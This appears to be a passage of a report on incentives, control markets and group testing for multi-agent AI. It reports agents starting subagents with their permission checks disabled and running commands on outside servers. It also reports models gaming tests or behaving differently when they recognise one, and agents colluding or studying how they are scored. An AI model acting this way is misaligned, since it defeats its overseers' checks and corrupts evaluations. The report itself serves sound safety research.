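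The penalty must be larger if the monitor sometimes penalises honest agents by mistake. Suppose it catches 20% of offenders but also penalises 2% of honest agents. An agent that obeys the rule then faces an expected penalty of 0.02S, so breaking the rule adds only 0.18S, and S must be above about 56. If honest agents were as likely to be penalised as offenders, no penalty would deter violations.

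Fines assume that the offender will still be there to pay. A person can't easily change identity, but an operator can close an agent's account and start a copy under a new name, with the same weights and memory. Suppose the agent gains 10 by breaking a rule, has a one-in-five chance of being caught, and has left a deposit of 5 with the market. Even if the rules threaten a fine of 1,000, the agent can lose only its deposit, an average loss of 1. The deposit would have to be above 50 for the average loss to exceed the gain.

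Copies cause another problem if they share a deposit. Suppose ten copies share one deposit of 60, and each can gain 10 by cheating. If all ten cheat, they gain 100. The chance that the monitor catches at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so they lose about 54 on average. Each copy needs its own deposit, because the shared one doesn't deter all ten from cheating, although it would have deterred a single agent.

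A good reputation can serve as a deposit too. Suppose a trusted agent earns 2 more per job than a newcomer, and becoming trusted takes 30 jobs. Abandoning its name then costs the agent 60, which is enough to deter it from cheating for a gain of 10. But every honest newcomer also has to give up 60 before customers trust it. Making entry easier for newcomers would also make it cheaper for cheats to start again under a new name. Reputation also doesn't deter an agent that is about to stop trading.

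### Making the owner pay

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an Australian government report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), says that deterrents such as dismissal and liability don't apply to agents because their identities don't last. The most promising response is to hold an agent's owner responsible, since the owner's identity usually does last.

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable identity linked to the verified legal identity of its owner. Starting a new copy of an agent would then not avoid a penalty, because the same owner would have to pay it. Owners would therefore have a reason to choose safer models and limit what their agents can do.

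They would also require deposits for important tasks. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had been malicious or negligent, the deposit would go to whoever it harmed or to an insurance fund. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. The scheme relies heavily on the overseer, which can make mistakes and which an agent might trick or bribe.

Even a known owner may not be able to pay. A small company could run thousands of agents and go bankrupt after one serious accident, leaving the victims with only the deposit and any insurance. Sometimes nobody can find the owner. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that registers in the Caribbean and hides behind secrecy laws. They suggest that some AI systems might have to register as legal persons, as companies do, so that courts have something to penalise. But a registered system with no assets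 would have little to lose, so registration would still need deposits or insurance.

It may also be unclear which owner should pay. Reid and colleagues point out that some harm comes from the interaction of several agents, with no single faulty action. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to company law, under which a firm is liable as a whole even when no single employee caused the harm. Holding a group of agents liable as a whole works well if one company owns them all. If the agents belong to five companies, someone still has to decide how much each company pays.

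### Controlled markets for agents

Tomašev and colleagues think general AI may first appear in a network of narrower agents, and they want such networks to operate inside controlled markets. Agents would get outside information only through approved channels. People would check important outputs, such as payments, before they took effect. A permanent log would let investigators trace a harmful result back through a chain of agents.

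Each agent would register a role, such as data analyst, and would have access only to the tools and data the role requires. Software would monitor for signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group taking most of the computing power. It could respond by slowing a few agents or pausing the whole market, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast.

Fees would discourage smaller harms. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. An agent would pay a high fee if 95% of the data it added was redundant, and a low fee if the data was new and verifiable.

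Safety checks take time and money. If customers can't tell a safe agent from a reckless one, they will choose whichever is cheaper, and the safe agents will lose business. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safety certificates that customers can see and will pay extra for. Isolation has a drawback too. A market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets them do so is also a possible way out.

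Tomašev and colleagues' proposal differs from *Institutional AI* on how much agents should know about enforcement. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published all their rules, including the penalties. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers secret and change them, because agents could otherwise stay just below each threshold. The two approaches are partly compatible, because agents need to know the penalty for it to deter them but don't need to know exactly how the monitor works. A tax office, for example, can publish its fines without revealing which returns it will audit.

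*Institutional AI* tested small versions of several of these ideas, including automatic monitoring, a permanent log and penalties that increase with repeated offences. It didn't test deposits, isolation or human checks, and its firms couldn't escape a penalty by changing their names. Nobody has shown that the full set of measures would work, and Tomašev and colleagues say many of theirs still need to be developed. They also warn that whoever runs such a market would have great power over it, and that a company or a group of agents might take control of the safeguards.

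Reputation systems could affect people as well as agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes a social-welfare scenario in which norms among agents lead to "implicit social scoring". If agents that handle benefits or loans shared their judgements about applicants, one agent's mistake about a person could affect all of that person's later applications, even though nobody had decided to create a scoring system.

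### One owner, several owners or none

Many companies don't need markets or fines to control their AI agents, because they own all the agents in their systems. Such a company can change an agent's permissions or shut it down, and a fine would only move money between its own accounts. Reid and colleagues therefore classify systems by who can make and enforce the rules. One organisation may control every agent, several may agree to shared rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. The less of the system a company controls, the more it depends on measures it can't apply alone.

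Many of the controls recommended for agents within one company are ordinary engineering. In one of the report's examples, an employee asks an assistant to book a trip to Sydney, and the assistant passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The booking agent wrongly assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the request had to be a form with fields for the departure airport and class, the booking agent would find those fields empty and ask for the missing details.

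A company may not realise that its agent shares a system with agents it doesn't control. For example, it may build a customer-service agent for human customers, but some customers may send agents of their own. In Reid and colleagues' conversations with Australian companies and other industry representatives, deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026, apart from coding agents that start helper agents.

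The report describes possible controls but does not test them, and it leaves each organisation to choose among them according to the risk. It is most useful for showing who can act, because a rule that works inside one company may have nobody to enforce it when agents from several companies interact.

### Rules at machine speed

Human institutions depend on people having time to notice a problem and respond. Anthropic warns that people may not have that time as agents interact more with one another. Reid and colleagues add that a failure could spread through a group before anyone can step in. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human checks may be too slow for their markets to stay competitive, and that capable agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people doing the checks.

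Ordinary software can solve part of this problem. In *Institutional AI*, it detected offences and applied penalties without waiting for a person. The first penalty took effect after about five rounds on average. If a market ran 30 rounds a second, the speed at which Anthropic's agents flooded a job queue, five rounds would take a sixth of a second.

But software can also apply a bad rule very quickly. At 30 rounds a second, a program with a badly chosen threshold could make 108,000 wrong decisions in the hour before a person reviewed it. Software should therefore impose only penalties that are easy to reverse, such as a short pause or a temporary hold on a deposit, and people should decide on permanent bans and confiscation. Even a pause can do harm if the paused agents run something essential, and an agent might learn to trigger a pause to hurt a rival.

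Norms may also change too fast for people to follow. Leibo and colleagues expect agents to copy norms imperfectly and keep the ones that help them communicate, so norms could evolve among machines without people deciding on them. Agents might enforce these norms by cutting one another off from data, computing power or the network. If developers trained new models on text these agents wrote, and people had no way to penalise the agents, the norms could drift away from human values.

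Leibo and colleagues suggest that a system that learns norms from its users could learn a new norm immediately but not act on it until the norm had passed safety tests. This could help prevent cases like that of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users deliberately taught to produce offensive messages in 2016. A developer can impose such a delay on a model's training, but it's harder to impose on agents that write rules for one another while they work, as the agents in the July 2026 incident did.

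## Testing groups of agents

A company that wants to hold back a new norm until it passes a safety test needs to test groups of agents. Testing one agent can't show how a group will behave, because that depends on the agent's partners, the size of the group, the channels between its members and how long they run. LOLA agents do well at Chicken against ordinary learners but crash into each other. Larger groups of GPT-4o agents settled on a word that small groups often rejected, and Gemini 4 Argon overtook two OpenAI models only when the agents had a message board. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used their message board for more than two days before they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, so a two-day test would have missed their worst behavior.

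### How many groups there are

Suppose ten kinds of agent are in use and a task needs eight agents, which may include several of the same kind. To count the possible groups, line up the eight agents by kind and put nine dividers between the ten kinds. That makes 17 positions, and each choice of eight positions for the agents gives a different group. The number of groups is

17! / (8! × 9!) = 24,310.

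Ten different agents can form 24,310 groups of eight, if a group can include several copies of the same agent. Testing each group for an hour, one after another, would take nearly three years. A developer that tests only groups containing its own agent still has 11,440 to test. If each of the eight agents has a different job, there are 100 million ways to fill the jobs. These figures are for one task, one set of communication channels and one version of each model. Testers can only try a sample, so what they find depends heavily on which partners they choose for each agent.

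### Partners the agents have never met

Agents that train only with copies of themselves tend to develop habits that work only with those copies. The main way to detect this is a zero-shot test, which places trained agents among unfamiliar partners without further training.

DeepMind built Melting Pot to test how agents behave in groups with players they haven't met in training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a carmaker that doesn't know whether its driverless cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Researchers can train their agents for as long as they like in a simulated world, such as the apple-picking game with a river to clean, but they can't train them with the other players used in the test. Those players are bots that the designers trained separately,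 including one that cleans the river only if others do.

In "visitor" tests, the bots outnumber the trained agents, which have to fit in with the bots' conventions. In "resident" tests, the trained agents are the majority and have to cope with a few newcomers. A third kind of test uses only copies of one trained agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like it. Some agents that did well in a chemistry game failed this test because each had learned one job and relied on others to do the rest.

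The score starts from R, the average reward of the trained agents, leaving out the bots. The designers then rescale it to

(R − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where the lowest result usually comes from an agent that moves at random and the highest from an "exploiter", an agent that trained on the test itself. Rescaling makes different games comparable, but it can mislead. Suppose random play earns −100, steady defection earns 0 and the best result anyone achieved is 5. Defection then scores 0.95. Something like this happened in a game with coloured coins, where every method seemed to do well although none of the agents had learned to cooperate.

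In the 2021 version of the Melting Pot tests, agents trained to maximise the group's total reward did worse overall than selfish ones. In the stag hunt, some of them matched the selfish agents in training but did little better than random play among strangers, because they had only learned to cooperate and defectors exploited them. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the next version, which had over 50 worlds and 250 tests. In that version, the agents trained on total reward were the best at the stag hunt. Both the tests and the training had changed, so neither result is strong evidence about cooperative training in general. In one cooking test, agents acting at random beat every trained agent because they stayed out of the way of bots that knew how to cook.

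A later contest drew 23 teams, whose agents faced 51 unseen tests. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the results with labels for the social skills each test required. The higher-scoring entries stood out mainly in tests that required none of these skills, while some lower-scoring entries were better at following conventions and returning favours. The winner used hand-written rules for particular worlds. The labels were too crude to separate some skills, since "partner choice", "time pressure" and "ostracism" applied to exactly the same tests. Still, the contest shows that agents can win a test of cooperation without being especially cooperative.

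### From game worlds to language models

The Concordia contest applied the same method to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 teams whose agents took part in text-based stories. The agents played workers deciding whether to strike, fruit sellers haggling, and village elders negotiating an alliance against raiders. Another language model, the game master, decided what happened after each action. Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and could change only the software around it, such as its memory.

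In 14 unseen scenarios, the average score was 0.426 out of 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple "rational" agent that the organisers used for comparison. Scores were typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so the teams may have tuned their agents too closely to those scenarios. Gemma 2 is now old and sometimes produced irrelevant text, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents.

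Newer models do much better at cooperating with unfamiliar partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), language models wrote programs to play two cooperative games, Overcooked V2 and Yokai. The models could test their programs only against copies, but the programs achieved the best results so far with unseen partners, including programs by models from other families. The players in these games share a goal, however, while Concordia also covered situations where players' interests differ, which matter more for conflict and collusion.

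Other researchers have worked on the choice of partners. *PopGen* (2026) uses language models to generate training partners with varied habits, and reports how an agent does with the worst of its unseen partners. Safety testers most need to see this worst case, and an average can hide it. For example, an agent that scores 100 with three partners and 0 with a fourth averages 75. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tested agents in Melting Pot's mining game with three official bots that were kept out of training, but only in pairs.

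*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists safety tests including AgentLeak, which has 1,000 scenarios for finding leaks of private information, and TAMAS, which has 300 attacks on groups of agents working in fields such as medicine and law. Every kind of group tested with TAMAS was highly vulnerable. The survey calls such tests broad in topics but narrow in method.

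### What developers test before release

AI companies publish a report called a system card with most major models. In August 2026, Anderson found only one multi-agent test in these cards, Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic ability tests for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's July card for that model lists three such tests, all in the chapter on capabilities. They cover web research by groups of agents, programming by groups, and different software set-ups for running the groups.

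Little had changed by 1 September, when Anthropic published the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The card kept the tests of programming and software set-ups, again under capabilities, and no heading in its safety and alignment chapters mentions a test of groups. While monitoring use inside the company, Anthropic did notice that in very rare cases the model started subagents with their permission checks switched off. This and other ways of getting round safeguards occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but a company with a million completions a day could still see dozens of cases daily.

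Ability tests can reveal safety problems if testers check how a group got its answers. When Anthropic rechecked web-research results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, it flagged 11 unintended solutions by groups and three by single agents that it had not found before. The groups may have searched more, so this isn't a fair comparison. With the leaked answers removed, the groups still solved eight of the 11 problems, so their score fell by only a quarter of a point. Testers who looked only at the score would have seen almost no sign of the shortcuts.

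Anthropic has studied collusion and conflict between its agents too, but it published those experiments separately in August.

### Measures that matter for safety

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, recommends measuring how many tasks a group completes, how long it takes, how much text it uses and how many of its messages are useful. Agents that colluded effectively as a cartel would score well on all four, so safety testing needs other measures, most obviously harm to outsiders.

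Melting Pot offers a starting point. Leibo and colleagues also measured the average reward of the bots, to see whether the trained agents' success came at the bots' expense. The bots usually earned more alongside agents trained on total reward. A second measure shows how evenly the bots share their earnings. For m bots with earnings r₁ to rₘ, none of them negative, it is

1 − (sum of |rᵢ − rⱼ| over all i and j) / (2m × total earnings).

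On a measure of equality, two agents that earn 5 each score 1, while two that earn 9 and 1 score 0.6. In the game of Chicken, training agents on total reward greatly raised their average earnings but made those earnings slightly less equal. Neither average earnings nor equality covers anyone outside the game. A test of pricing agents therefore has to include customers and record what they pay, because otherwise a cartel will look harmless.

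A second useful measure is how a group responds to an order to stop. The handbook recommends a monitoring agent that can halt the whole system, and testers should check that the halt works. If each agent in a group of 1,000 independently obeys 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them stop is only about 37%. One agent that continues may not matter, unless it can start new agents or restart the old ones. The test should therefore record what the group does in the hours after the order, including whether others take over the work of an agent that stopped. It should also include false orders from other agents, because a group that obeys every stop order is easy to sabotage.

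Testers can measure how bad behaviour spreads by planting it in a group of agents. A test called PsySafe gives one or more agents harmful personality traits and records whether dangerous conduct spreads through the group. The most informative measure is how many other agents each affected agent influences. Testers also need a comparison group in which the agent with the planted behaviour can't communicate, because copies of a model often make the same mistake independently, which can look like spread.

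The fourth measure is recovery after conflict. In Anthropic's test of three agents with incompatible instructions, most runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, while dozens with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were never resolved. Besides timing the recovery, testers should check what state the agents leave the system in and who made the final decision, because a lockout also ends a conflict quickly.

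### Why a good result may not last

Many experiments fill a group with copies of one model, so simulated partners are usually too alike. Generating varied partners, as *PopGen* does, should help, but a language model may not produce the habits that cause trouble in practice. An agent's success with partners from other model families is only partly reassuring, because those models were trained on much of the same text and may share assumptions.

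Agents may also recognise a test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated safety checks and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

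One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task that invited cheating. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task.

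Groups could make this problem worse, because an agent that recognises a test can tell the others. If each of 50 agents independently has a 5% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one notices is 92%. The agents in the July incident spent days discussing how their test was scored.

Rare failures are the hardest to test for. If a group fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be reasonably sure that failures happen in fewer than one run in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If each run used 80 agents for 12 hours, as in Anthropic's largest attempts to build a game, that would take 28.8 million agent-hours. Even 120 runs without a failure, the number of runs Anthropic used for each model in its conflict test, are consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.5%. Using more agents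 in each run doesn't solve this, because agents that influence one another don't provide independent results.

Testers can save many runs by planting a failure instead of waiting for one. If a bad practice starts in one run in 1,000 and then takes over the group one time in ten, measuring those two rates separately takes far fewer runs than measuring the combined rate of one in 10,000. But the estimate will be off if the planted failure spreads more or less easily than one that arises by itself.
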